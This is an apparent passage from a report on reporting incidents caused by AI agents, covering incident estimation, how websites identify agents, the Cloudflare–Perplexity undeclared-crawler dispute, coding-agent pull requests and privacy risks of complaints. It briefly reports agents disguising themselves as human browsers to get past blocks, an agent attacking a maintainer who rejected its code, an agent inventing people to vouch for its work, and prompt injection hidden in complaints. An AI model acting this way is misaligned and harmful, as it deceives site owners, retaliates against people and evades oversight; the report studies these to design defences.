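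Estimating the total number of incidents from the overlap between two lists mainly assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. Suppose platforms tell deployers about 24 more of their incidents. The deployers' list grows from 80 to 104 and the overlap from 24 to 48, so the estimate falls from 400 to 260, although there are still 400 incidents. If platforms instead don't record 12 incidents that deployers have already dealt with, the platforms' list shrinks from 120 to 108 and the overlap from 24 to 12, so the estimate rises to 720.

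Medical researchers often have to estimate totals from overlapping lists that are not independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors who supply one database often notify the others as well, which makes the estimated total too low. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes that researchers need at least three lists to test for such links. The French review found only one study that used three.

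Another remedy is to merge lists that are obviously connected. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* combined two closely linked official sources and compared the result with church records. A collector could likewise merge the lists kept by platforms and deployers that exchange reports, then compare the merged list with incidents found by outside researchers. The researchers' list would help only if their search was independent of the other lists, unlike several of the searches in 2026.

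The collector must also recognise when two entries describe the same incident, which is difficult if, for example, the platform records an account name and the deployer a session number. If the collector misses half of the 24 matches, the estimate doubles to 800. *Estimating annual deaths from stroke in adults under 70 years of age* faced a similar problem in Sierra Leone, where ages and the spelling of names varied between records, so the researchers added a second estimate that allowed for missed matches. A shared incident number would avoid much of this trouble, provided that issuing it didn't reveal the incident to the other side.

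Serious incidents also cause bias because they are likely to appear on both lists, while minor ones are likely to appear on neither. The overlap then makes both lists look more complete than they are. A collector can reduce this error by estimating the numbers of serious and minor incidents separately, but it may have too few matches among the minor ones for a reliable estimate.

No formula can account for harms that neither side can detect. A charity's donors might believe an agent's false claim and never learn it was false, while the deployer's log shows an ordinary email. If agents caused 300 such harms in addition to the 400, the two lists would still contain 120 and 80 incidents with 24 in common, and the estimate would still be 400.

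## Whether receiving parties can tell which agent acted

A collector can compare agents only if somebody can work out which agent each report concerns. This takes little effort for email and payments, but a visit to a website reveals much less about who made it.

Suppose the software company's sales agent moves on from email and starts filling in contact forms. The owner of a small shop receives a sales pitch through her form and looks up the visit in her server's log:

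```
203.0.113.77 [03/Nov/2026:09:14:02] "POST /contact" 200
"Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) ... Chrome/142.0.0.0"
```

The log contains a network address that belongs to a cloud company and the browser name of ordinary Chrome on Windows. The recipient can't tell from it which model wrote the pitch, which product the model ran in, who deployed it or which user gave the instruction.

### Four identifiers

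The table lists what an agent can leave behind, from the weakest identifier to the strongest.

| Identifier | Model | Product | Deployer | User | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared browser name | Rarely | Yes, if honest | No | No | Anyone can copy it |
| Network address | No | If the developer publishes its addresses | If the deployer owns the address | Sometimes, on a home connection | Many agents use rented machines |
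| Account name | No | Sometimes | Sometimes, to the platform | Sometimes, to the platform | New accounts are often free |
| Signed request | No | Yes, if the developer signs | Only if the deployer signs | No | Signing is optional |

Every browser sends websites a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser, and an honest agent can put its product's name there. Meunier and Major (2026) note in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that anyone can send the same string. Even an honest agent has a reason to call itself Chrome, because some pages may not display properly otherwise.

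A network address is harder to fake, since the website's reply has to reach it. But an agent on a rented machine shares its address range with the cloud company's other customers, which is why the traffic on the German wiki could be traced only to Microsoft. If the agent runs on its user's own computer, it has the same address as the user's own browsing.

An account lets a platform link an agent's actions to each other, suspend the agent and look up whatever details it gave when registering. Outsiders usually see only the account name, and agents can use thousands of names, as they did on the wiki.

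### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth does for web visits roughly what DKIM does for email.

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes the public one at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address in the request.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can record that web address as the visitor's identity, and limit or block it.

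No prior agreement is necessary, so a small shop could check an agent it had never heard of. A hosting company could also check agents for the shop.

Meunier and Major say a valid signature shows that somebody holding a key published at a given web address signed the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the visit. If OpenAI signs a request from ChatGPT Agent, a shop can identify the product and its developer but would have to ask OpenAI about the user. The draft allows several signatures on one request, so a deployer could add its own to the developer's.

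The signature also doesn't have to cover the text that the agent submits. The shop owner could show that a signed request reached her site at 09:14, but she couldn't prove from the signature alone what the agent wrote in the form. An agent can include a digest of the text in the signature, and a reporting scheme would benefit from requiring this.

Web Bot Auth is not yet an approved standard. The IETF working group's first version dates from September 2026 and expires in March 2027 unless the group updates it. It replaced a draft that Meunier and Major, of Cloudflare and Google, had submitted as individuals. The blog explainer *web-bot-auth* gives 30 April 2026 as the group's target for submitting its specifications for approval, so the work is running late. Some companies already use Web Bot Auth, including Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up many websites and verifies these signatures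 for its customers.

### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agent products as they stood at the end of 2025. For 21 of them, there was no documentation that the product told users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Seven products published stable user-agent strings and network addresses that a website could check, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six used Chrome-like strings and home or local addresses, which made them look like human visitors.

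Some developers advertise that their agents are hard to detect. Browser Use promotes an agent that gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the companies that use them, so a shop owner dealing with a software company's agent would depend on that company to disclose it.

The Index probably undercounts good practice somewhat, because Staufer and colleagues read public documents without testing the products, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. But the Index covers prominent products, and an agent that a small firm assembles for itself is unlikely to have better documentation. The Index also counts products rather than visits, so if ChatGPT Agent made half of all agent visits, half of the visits would carry a signature even though only one of the 30 products signs.

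Knowing the product isn't enough to identify the model at fault. Nearly all the products used models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, but at least nine let the customer choose between providers.

### Crawlers and robots.txt

Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for search engines and AI training, have been declaring their names for longer than AI agents have. A website can use a file called robots.txt to list which pages each named crawler may visit. Crawlers can ignore the file, so compliance is a rough test of how far websites can rely on the good faith of the people who run automated visitors.

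*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports an experiment on an institution's website. The researchers used four versions of the site's robots.txt file for two weeks each, ranging from almost no restrictions to a near-total ban, and measured how often known bots complied.

| Type of bot | Wait 30 seconds between pages | Visit only one part of the site | Stay out entirely |
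|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Headless browsers | 4% | 28% | 1% |

The uneven figures for AI assistants are a reason for caution. The averages give more weight to busier bots, so one company's crawler can dominate a category's average. Some bots met the 30-second rule only because they rarely visited. During the near-total ban, 15 of 47 bots never requested the robots.txt file.

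Headless browsers, which run without a visible window, are the category closest to many web agents. Most gave no recognisable name, and as a group they complied least. The study could not measure bots that passed as ordinary Chrome, so its figures probably overstate how well automated visitors behave as a whole.

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that seven large companies' crawlers, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, obeyed robots.txt on the researchers' test sites, while Bytespider read the file and ignored it. Of the 23 crawlers tested from third-party AI assistants, 20 never fetched the file. A website can therefore expect crawlers from a few well-known companies to identify themselves and follow its rules, but it can expect much less from the many small companies.

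### Cloudflare and Perplexity

In 2025, Cloudflare investigated complaints from some of its customers that Perplexity, an AI search company, could still read their pages after they had blocked both of its declared crawlers. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes Cloudflare's unusually thorough attempt to identify the automated visitor.

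Cloudflare first confirmed that the customers' blocks were working. It then bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all bots from them and asked Perplexity's assistant what they contained. The assistant answered in detail. When Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests arrived labeled as coming from Chrome on a Mac, from addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare estimated that this undeclared crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day across its network, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared one. In the same test, ChatGPT's crawler stopped when it was barred. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic.

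Perplexity replied in *Agents or Bots?* (2025) that Cloudflare had blamed it for somebody else's traffic. It attributed the 3 to 6 million requests to BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers, and said its own use of BrowserBase came to fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that an assistant fetching a page for a user who has just asked a question is not a crawler, and that blocking such assistants would create a "two-tiered internet".

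The test domains are strong evidence that Perplexity could get pages from sites that had blocked its declared crawlers. Perplexity's argument about users doesn't explain why those requests were labelled as coming from Chrome. Cloudflare's estimate of millions of requests is much weaker, because it recognised the traffic by a fingerprint whose details it didn't publish. If that fingerprint matched BrowserBase's browsers in general, the estimate would have included other customers' traffic, and Perplexity's requests could be 1.5% or less of Cloudflare's figure. Both companies had money at stake, including Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots.

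The customers noticed the problem, but none of them could have shown who was responsible. Cloudflare could, because it sees traffic to many websites and could make Perplexity's assistant visit a page that nobody else knew about. Someone collecting reports about agents could use the same method on any product open to the public. It wouldn't work on the software company's private sales agent, which takes instructions only from the company.

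### An agent in the customer's browser

An agent's developer may also decline to identify it to the receiving party. Perplexity's shopping assistant is part of Comet, a browser that runs on the user's computer. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorised to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

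A federal appeals court threw out Amazon's injunction against Perplexity on 4 August. The judges decided that the person using Comet is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking laws it had relied on (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The court let the ruling stand in September. The case continues, and Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service.

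Attribution depends on the agent's design as much as on the law. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supported Perplexity, explains that the user's browser contacts Amazon and Perplexity's servers never do. Amazon therefore sees a known customer logged in from their usual network address, and can identify the user without learning that an agent is doing the shopping. The ruling also gives developers a legal reason to prefer this design, which makes network addresses less useful for tracing agents.

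### Recognising an agent by its behaviour

A website can sometimes identify an agent that doesn't declare itself. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a test site that recorded how visitors set up their connections, what their browsers sent, and how they moved the mouse, typed and scrolled. They had six agents, people and traditional crawlers visit it. A simple classifier told all of them apart with 100% accuracy. Claude and Gemini looked almost identical at the network level, but they used the mouse and keyboard differently.

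The classifier distinguished three of the agents even though they were open-source frameworks running on the same OpenAI model, so the fingerprint comes mainly from the software around the model. The shop owner could learn from it that her visitor used Browser Use, for example, but thousands of deployers may use that framework.

Identifying six known agents with perfect accuracy is also easier than the real task, in which hundreds of products visit a website, many of them new, and developers change their software every few weeks. After only three requests, the classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications, was just above 60%. An agent that fills in one form and leaves may not make many more requests than that. The method also requires a script that records visitors' mouse movements, which human visitors might reasonably dislike.

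### Coding agents

Open-source software is the one area where receiving parties already judge the work of named agents in public. Someone who wants to change a project on the code-hosting site GitHub submits a pull request, and the project's maintainers either merge it or close it. *AIDev* (2026) is a dataset of pull requests from five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that the dataset contains 932,791 pull requests, which its creators identified through the agents' own accounts, labels and other metadata. Most research on the dataset uses a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 popular projects.

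Even these labels can be weak evidence of what an agent did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) identified projects using Codex by searching for branch names that begin with "codex/", a prefix anyone can type. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) excluded Codex, which accounts for 65% of the popular-project subset, because its label doesn't show how much of a fix the agent contributed. Maintainers had rejected 1,497 of the 3,225 fixes from the other four agents (46%).

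Acceptance rates vary widely with the agent and the sample. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that maintainers accepted 83% of Codex's pull requests and 45% of Copilot's. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) used the same dataset but put Copilot at 68%, having kept only 7,156 closed requests that came from projects with permissive licences and had a comment from someone other than the creator. The choice of sample can evidently shift an agent's acceptance rate by more than 20 percentage points. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) used a third selection, closed requests in projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), and found that 6,774 of 11,048 (61%) had been merged.

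Outside that dataset, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that people made with Claude Code. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and just over half of those were merged without further changes.

A rejected pull request usually hasn't harmed anyone. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a hand-checked sample in which most rejections happened because reviewers abandoned the request, the work duplicated something else, or the code failed automatic tests. Such rejections take up some of a reviewer's time, which adds up. An accepted change isn't necessarily safe either, because it may contain a flaw that nobody has noticed.

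Many of these pull requests were also invited. Copilot typically starts work when a maintainer assigns it a task, so the person judging the result may have asked for it. Uninvited code from a stranger's agent is much closer to the unwanted sales pitch, and counting invited and uninvited pull requests together hides the uninvited ones, which matter most here. An acceptance rate also wouldn't record harm that follows a routine rejection, such as the agent's blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh.

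GitHub already labels agents' requests and knows how many there are. It could learn more by asking maintainers, when they close one, to choose between "not needed", "poor quality" and "harmful or abusive".

### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Chan and colleagues argue for "identity binding", which links an agent's actions to a person or company that can answer for them. They compare it to a car's number plate. It would give someone harmed by an agent a way to seek redress, and people who knew this might be more willing to deal with agents. A voluntary scheme is weaker because an agent that identifies itself can attract more complaints than one that doesn't. Requiring every agent to identify itself would remove that disadvantage for honest deployers.

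One objection to identifiers is that they could let websites track a person across the internet. For this reason, Meunier and Major advise against giving individuals their own keys and prefer keys that represent a company or a role. That works for the software company, but someone who runs a personal agent at home is both the deployer and the user, so a key that identifies the deployer also identifies the user. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the person's identity and release it only when necessary, for example in a legal case. The website would see a number that doesn't reveal who the person is.

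Discrimination is harder to deal with, because a developer that expects websites to block its agent will not identify it. Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself partly so that Amazon could block it. EFF and its allies, including the browser maker Mozilla, argue that giving website owners this veto would undermine competition, and Amazon has its own shopping assistant. According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), one large network now blocks bots it classifies as agents from pages with advertising, by default for new domains. Websites can have good reasons for this, since agents don't look at advertisements.

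It might help if each agent carried a sealed identifier, a code that a website could attach to a complaint but only the collector of complaints could decode. The website could then report an agent without being able to favour one company's agents over another's. It could still turn away every visitor with a code, so the law might also have to limit when websites may refuse agents.

The remaining objection is that anyone who means to hide will ignore the rule. Meunier and Major accept that this is true of their own protocol, which they designed for honest clients. Email providers eventually dealt with the same problem by treating unauthenticated mail with suspicion. Websites can't easily treat unsigned requests the same way, because human visitors don't sign theirs and nobody wants to make them, so an agent without an identifier can always pass for a person.

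This objection rules out relying on identifiers to catch criminals, but it matters much less for finding accidental failures. The software company isn't trying to hide, and might even want to know that its agent is annoying shopkeepers. Identifiers are less reliable when an agent conceals itself without its deployer's approval, as when an agent in AISI's tests invented people to vouch for its code. In such cases, the deployer's network equipment would have to add the signature, where the agent can't interfere with it.

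### Reports that need no identifier

Affected parties can already report many failures. A sales pitch has to name the seller, so a shop owner who receives one from a software company can complain to the company without knowing anything about its agent. She should keep in mind that a rival may have sent the pitch to embarrass the company. If the agent used an account on a platform, the platform can act on a complaint about that account.

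A deployer can also recognise its own agent from details that mean nothing to the victim, as OpenAI did once it compared evidence with Hugging Face. A report is therefore more useful if it includes the exact time, the network address, any account names and the text the agent left behind. Those details could also help a hub match reports, for instance when 40 shops receive the same odd sentence in the same week.

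A collector needs identifiers to compare agents. They also matter for failures that leave little other evidence, such as an order for the wrong goods that looks like the customer's own mistake. Even a complete set of identifiers would seldom reveal which model an agent was running. The deployer usually knows the model and version, so a collector looking for faults common to many deployers' agents would have to get that information from the deployers.

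## Privacy risks and misuse of reports

The details that help a deployer recognise its own agent, such as the time, the network address and the text the agent left behind, can also identify people, including some who had nothing to do with the complaint. Reports can also be false, and a collector that hides reporters' identities will find it harder to detect the false ones.

### Whose information a report can expose

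- The person who reports. A freelance designer complains about a company's sales agent, and the company, which is also one of her clients, finds out.
- People named in what the agent wrote. An agent asks about support for a pupil with epilepsy but writes to the wrong school, and the school forwards the message to a collector.
- The agent's user. A man's personal agent sends a clinic 12 booking requests in an hour. The clinic's report contains his name, his home network address and the kind of appointment he wanted.
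- A victim with a security weakness. An organisation reports that an agent got in by guessing a password. Until the organisation changes the password, anyone who reads the report can get in the same way.

Removing the reporter's name would do nothing for the pupil or the clinic's patient.

### Hiding the complainer's address

Mailbox providers used to hide complainers by replacing their names with a row of x's. The sender then couldn't tell whether ten complaints came from ten people or from one person under attack. Falk and Kucherawy (2012), in *Redaction of Potentially Sensitive Data from Mail Abuse Reports*, proposed a replacement that hides the name but stays the same for each person. In their example, Bob complains about an email sent to bob@example.net:

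1. Bob's provider joins a secret word to his name. The word in the example is "potatoes", which gives "potatoesbob".
2. It puts the result through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a scrambled string and is hard to reverse.
3. It writes the string in place of "bob", so the report shows the recipient as rZ8cqXWGiKHzhz1MsFRGTysHia4=@example.net.

If Bob complains again, the same string appears in the report. If the hash didn't include the secret word, the sender could hash every name on its mailing list and see which one matched.

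The sender can usually identify Bob anyway, because the report still contains the Message-ID, a code that the sender's own system gave the email and that the sender can look up in its logs. Falk and Kucherawy acknowledge this, so they don't insist on strong cryptography. They expect providers to vet the senders that receive reports. A provider could remove the Message-ID as well, but an honest sender would then struggle to find the faulty campaign or take Bob off its list.

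Emails written by agents make it harder to hide the recipient's identity in a report. If an agent writes a different message to each of 500 strangers, the text itself identifies the recipient, even with the address removed. For example, a report might quote the line "I enjoyed your article on beekeeping". In 2012, Falk and Kucherawy thought it extremely unlikely that software could ever recognise every private detail in human writing. A language model would catch far more than the software of that time, but it might miss the beekeeping line, which identifies the recipient if only one of the 500 keeps bees.

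Even a report containing only the message's code proves to the sender that the mailbox exists because, as Benecke points out, its owner had to press a button to complain.

### Why most mailbox providers send only totals

Besides DMARC's daily totals, domain owners can ask for a failure report on each message that fails the checks. According to *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) Failure Reporting* (Jones and Vesely, 2026), a receiver normally sends this report almost immediately, with as much of the message's header and body as its privacy policy allows. An engineer can often see from the header which server is misconfigured.

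Email failure reports can disclose personal data to companies that have no connection to the person, as Todd Herr, who later co-edited the current DMARC standard, explained to Spam Resource (2024), a blog about email delivery. If a fraudster writes to a woman in the name of a bank she has never used, her mailbox provider may send the bank a failure report containing her personal data. Herr first thought failure reports were an ideal tool for finding faults, and understood this risk only later.

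Genuine mail also fails the checks. After talking to companies that process failure reports, Spam Resource got the impression that the reports were more likely to concern legitimate mail than forgeries. Jones and Vesely give product launches, dismissal notices and calendar invitations as examples of what can leak. Failure reports can also reveal who else is on a discussion list when someone posts to it.

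Jones and Vesely write that many large providers therefore limit failure reports or don't send them at all. None of the seven email providers that Ashiq and colleagues tested, including Gmail and Yahoo, supported failure reports.

### What EU data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person. In *Legal Opinion on the Compatibility of DMARC With the GDPR*, written for the German internet industry association eco, Küchler and Koetter interpret EU case law to mean that this includes a network address only if the company holding it has the means to link it to a person. The addresses in DMARC totals mostly belong to shared mail servers, so Küchler and Koetter conclude that the GDPR usually doesn't apply to them. Brotman goes further and states that the totals contain no personal information.

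By the same reasoning, the IP address of an agent running on a cloud company's servers will seldom identify anyone to the websites it visits, but the address of an agent running on its user's own computer may lead to one household. A website that can't tell where an agent is running would be safer treating its address as personal data.

Anyone in the EU who shares personal data needs a legal basis. Küchler and Koetter rule out consent, since a fraudster will never give it, and they find no contract to rely on. That leaves "legitimate interest", which requires a real purpose, data that is necessary for it, and that the other person's rights don't outweigh the interest. They think totals would pass this test even if they contained some personal data, but failure reports with subject lines or message text generally would not, except perhaps during a massive attack. German telecommunications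 secrecy also protects the text. They advise deleting the data in totals as soon as it is no longer needed, normally after seven days, so a collector that wants to follow trends for a year should store counts without addresses.

This is one industry association's view of the older DMARC standard, and it concerns companies that carry other people's mail. A shop owner who reports a sales pitch does so as its recipient, so the secrecy rules for carriers are much less of an obstacle for her. She still has to consider the GDPR if the pitch contains personal data.

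Replacing names with codes helps protect privacy, but it may not remove the duty to tell people how their reports will be shared. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned an EU authority that had asked a failed bank's shareholders and creditors for comments, then passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that coded data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it, because a recipient may be unable to identify anybody. But it also held that the authority's duty to inform people applied before the transfer, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The rules at issue bind EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data identically. A website that passes on coded complaints should therefore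 tell people, when they complain, who will receive their complaints.

The EU's definition of personal data is under negotiation. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add standards for coded data. They still have to reach a deal with the European Parliament.

### Adding up reports that nobody can read

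The simplest protection is a minimum group size. A collector might publish a figure about an agent only once 20 websites have reported that agent, much as Google withholds complaint rates based on too few users. Readers can sometimes get around this by subtracting one published figure from another. If the collector publishes a total of 38 for all websites and 37 for all websites except banks, readers can work out that exactly one bank complained. A minimum group size also doesn't prevent the collector's staff from reading every report.

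Prio, a system Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, removes the need to trust a single collector. Suppose three shops received 2, 0 and 3 unwanted messages from agent A and want to reveal the total but not their individual counts.

1. Each shop picks a random number from 0 to 99 and sends it to server 1.
2. It works out what it must add to that number to reach its true count, starting again from 0 after 99, and sends the answer to server 2.
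3. Each server adds up the numbers it received, also starting again from 0 after 99.
4. The servers publish their two sums, and anyone can add them together.

| | True count | Sent to server 1 | Sent to server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop 1 | 2 | 71 | 31 |
| Shop 2 | 0 | 18 | 82 |
| Shop 3 | 3 | 45 | 58 |
| Sum | 5 | 34 | 71 |

Adding 34 and 71 gives 105, which becomes 5. Server 1 receives 71 from the first shop, but the shop was equally likely to send 71 whatever its true count. The counts can be uncovered only by combining the servers' numbers, so independent organisations should run the servers.

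A dishonest shop could distort the total by sending two numbers that add up to 60. Prio therefore requires each shop to attach a mathematical proof that its hidden count lies within an agreed range, such as 0 to 5. The servers check the proof together without learning the count. The proof only confirms the range, so a shop can still claim 5 when the true count is 0.

The IETF's Distributed Aggregation Protocol standardizes the messages for this approach so that software from different makers can work together. Servers release a total only after a batch of reports reaches a minimum size, and they count each report in only one batch, which blocks the subtraction trick. But if the minimum is 100, somebody could submit 99 invented reports, wait for one real report to complete the batch, and subtract the invented ones from the total. False reports can therefore expose honest reporters as well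 as distort the totals. Adding a little random noise to each total makes this attack harder but the totals somewhat less accurate.

These systems also require the collector to choose its questions in advance. If it didn't include a category for invented endorsements, the totals can't show them.

### Waiting for matching complaints

A collector could instead receive complaints in a locked form and be able to open them only when enough people have sent the same one. STAR, which researchers at the browser company Brave developed, works roughly like this:

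1. The reporter's software locks the complaint with a key that it derives from the complaint's own content, so identical complaints have identical keys.
2. It attaches one fragment of the key, different from everyone else's.
3. When the collector has, say, ten fragments from matching complaints, it can rebuild the key and open all ten. Nine fragments are useless.

Account names are easy to guess, so a collector could try deriving keys from a list of likely names. STAR prevents this by having a separate server help create each key.

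The complaints open only if they match exactly. If an agent words every email differently, complaints that include the text of the emails will never open. Reporters would do better to submit something that stays the same from one email to the next, such as an account name or a web link.

FACTS, which Linsheng Liu and colleagues published in 2022, applies a similar idea to encrypted messaging apps. It keeps an approximate tally of complaints about each message without showing the app's operator which messages users complained about. Once a message's tally passes the threshold, the operator learns the message's content and who first sent it. FACTS also limits how much any one user can add to the tally, which makes floods of complaints less effective.

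Both systems are suited to nuisances that affect many people. An agent that breaks into one company and copies its database would never reach a threshold of ten.

### Proving that a message was really sent

When Facebook added encrypted chats to Messenger in 2016, it could no longer read the messages, so it had no way of knowing whether a reported message was genuine or the reporter had made it up. It solved this with message franking:

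1. The sender's app calculates a seal from the message and a random key. It hides the key inside the encrypted message and sends the seal alongside.
2. Facebook can't work out the message from the seal, but it stamps the seal with its own secret code, the sender and the time.
3. The recipient's app unlocks the message and checks that it fits the seal.
4. If the recipient reports it, the app sends Facebook the message, key, seal and stamp. Facebook repeats the calculation, and an invented message won't fit.

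A platform that hosts agents' private messages could confirm that a reported message is authentic. Ordinary email already allows something similar, because a recipient can submit the complete email with its DKIM signature. But removing private details from the signed part breaks the signature, so the mailbox provider would have to check the signature, then redact the message and vouch for the result.

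None of this shows that a message did any harm.

### False complaints from rivals

Copyright complaints show how people can misuse reports to hurt competitors or extort money. American law protects online services that promptly remove material after a complaint, so most services remove it before checking whether the complaint is valid. In November 2023 Google sued people it accused of using at least 65 accounts to send thousands of false copyright notices. The notices covered more than 117,000 web addresses, and Google said the senders wanted to remove their competitors' pages from its search results. In 2019 YouTube sued a man it accused of filing false copyright complaints to extort money from video makers. He settled, apologised and agreed to pay $25,000.

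Complaint reports about email are open to similar abuse. Benecke warns that an attacker could forge reports and guess message codes, hoping that the sender's software will automatically suspend accounts or unsubscribe people. Calculating each code with a secret key would prevent attackers from guessing a valid one. A deployer could attach such a code to every message its agent sends, and a collector could disregard complaints without one.

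The code that proves a complaint is genuine can also let the deployer identify who complained. An email platform could deal with this by checking the codes itself and giving the deployer only the number of valid complaints.

Other defences against misuse depend on who is reporting. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators can name expert organisations as "trusted flaggers", whose notices platforms must prioritise. When anyone often submits clearly unfounded notices, platforms must warn them and then temporarily stop processing their notices. Facebook disclosed in 2018 that it had begun scoring the trustworthiness of users who reported stories as false, because some people reported true stories that they disagreed with.

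A collector could weight reports about agents in the same way. Forty complaints from new accounts, weighted at 0.1 each, would count as 4, and five from experienced moderators, weighted at 0.9 each, would count as 4.5. This weakens attacks that rely on new accounts, but it also discounts honest people who report only once. The moderator who first noticed OpenAI's agents on the German wiki would probably have been a new reporter. A collector should therefore check a random sample of low-weight reports, especially those that describe something new.

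American law lets the target of a false copyright notice claim damages, but only if the sender knowingly misrepresented the facts. The same standard seems right for penalties for false reports about agents, because a volunteer who risks a fine for mistaking a human spammer for an agent will stop reporting.

### Floods of reports

The prospect of payment can attract large numbers of bad reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer program curl, estimated in mid-2025 that about a fifth of the security reports the project received were worthless AI-generated text. Only about one in 20 reports described a genuine flaw. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Compensation for harm caused by AI agents could also attract invented claims, as card refunds already do.

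A flood can also consist entirely of true reports. Jones and Vesely describe an attacker who sends huge numbers of emails in a victim's name. Every receiver that supports failure reports then sends the victim a report for each email. Jones and Vesely advise receivers to hold reports for a while, merge similar ones and cap the number sent per minute. Merging reports is better for a collector than discarding them, provided each merged report records how many events it covers.

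Brotman warns that attackers might send false totals in bulk to influence a domain owner's decisions, or malformed files that overload the software reading them. A report about a harmful message may contain harmful material itself, so Jones and Vesely suggest disabling links and removing attachments. If a collector uses a language model to read reports about agents, an attacker could also put instructions to the model inside a complaint. The model that sorts reports should therefore not be able to suspend an agent or contact anyone.

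### Retaliation

Blue Security, an anti-spam company, had several hundred thousand members in 2006. For each spam message a member reported, the company's software sent a complaint to the website it advertised. The company also offered spammers a tool that deleted members from their mailing lists without revealing who the members were.

A spammer ran a mailing list through the tool and compared the result with the original. The missing addresses belonged to members, who then received threats and much more spam. Attackers also forced the company's website offline, and the company closed the service in May 2006. Scrambling the member list had protected members only from people who didn't already have their addresses. A shared do-not-contact list for agents would have the same weakness if any deployer could test addresses against it.

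An AI agent may read a complaint about itself before any human does. Complaints about the AI Village's emails, for example, arrived in the agents' own inbox. This could expose the person complaining to retaliation, since one agent attacked Scott Shambaugh after he turned down its code. Deployers should therefore publish a reporting address that their agents can't read. Collectors can also release complaints weekly instead of immediately, because a complaint that arrives two minutes after an agent contacts a shop almost certainly came from that shop.

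### Anonymity, verification and detail

A collector that knows who its reporters are can check them, weight their reports and punish persistent liars, but its records could leak. Anonymous tokens could reduce that risk while preserving some of these checks. For example, a web hosting company could give each customer five digital tokens a month, using a form of cryptography that prevents anyone from linking a token to the customer who received it. If the collector accepts only reports that come with an unused token, it knows that each report came from a real customer and that no customer sent more than five a month.

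Somebody with 100 cheap websites would still get 500 tokens. The collector also can't track the accuracy of a reporter it never recognises, so it has to choose between this kind of anonymity and weighting reports by past accuracy. Tokens seem the better choice for minor nuisances, where the main danger is a flood of reports, but a report that might get an agent shut down should come from somebody the collector can question.

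If the collector shares only totals, a deployer might learn that 300 websites complained of false statements last week but not what its agent said. The collector could ask reporters to keep the evidence themselves and send only a category. If the totals then rose sharply, it could publish a request for examples, and 20 redacted ones might be enough for the deployer to find the cause in its logs. Jones and Vesely similarly recommend that email receivers that send failure reports limit them to specific investigations.

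A reporting system can limit privacy risks by collecting brief reports first and asking for evidence later. If 300 people report a problem and 20 of them agree to provide evidence, only those 20 have to share private details. This process is far too slow for an intrusion or a theft, and a single victim's report may never raise the totals enough to prompt a request for evidence. People who suffer serious harm therefore need a way to send a full report straight away, which only a small number of staff may read.

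## Reporting channels for agent incidents, existing and proposed

As of December 2026, someone harmed by an agent can write to the company that trained its model, submit the case to a public database or, if the harm is catastrophic, use a government form. The people who set up these channels mostly had other reporters or problems in mind. The shop owner who found an unwanted sales pitch in her contact form can use very few of them, and none would combine her complaint with those from other shops.

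### Developers' own channels

AI companies' feedback forms mainly serve their users. A ChatGPT user can send OpenAI the ID of a conversation that went wrong, which, as Ezell and colleagues explain, lets the company find the activity log. A shop owner affected by someone else's agent has no such ID, because the conversation was between the agent and that other person. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that some developers had no public channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms did not always include a question about what had happened.

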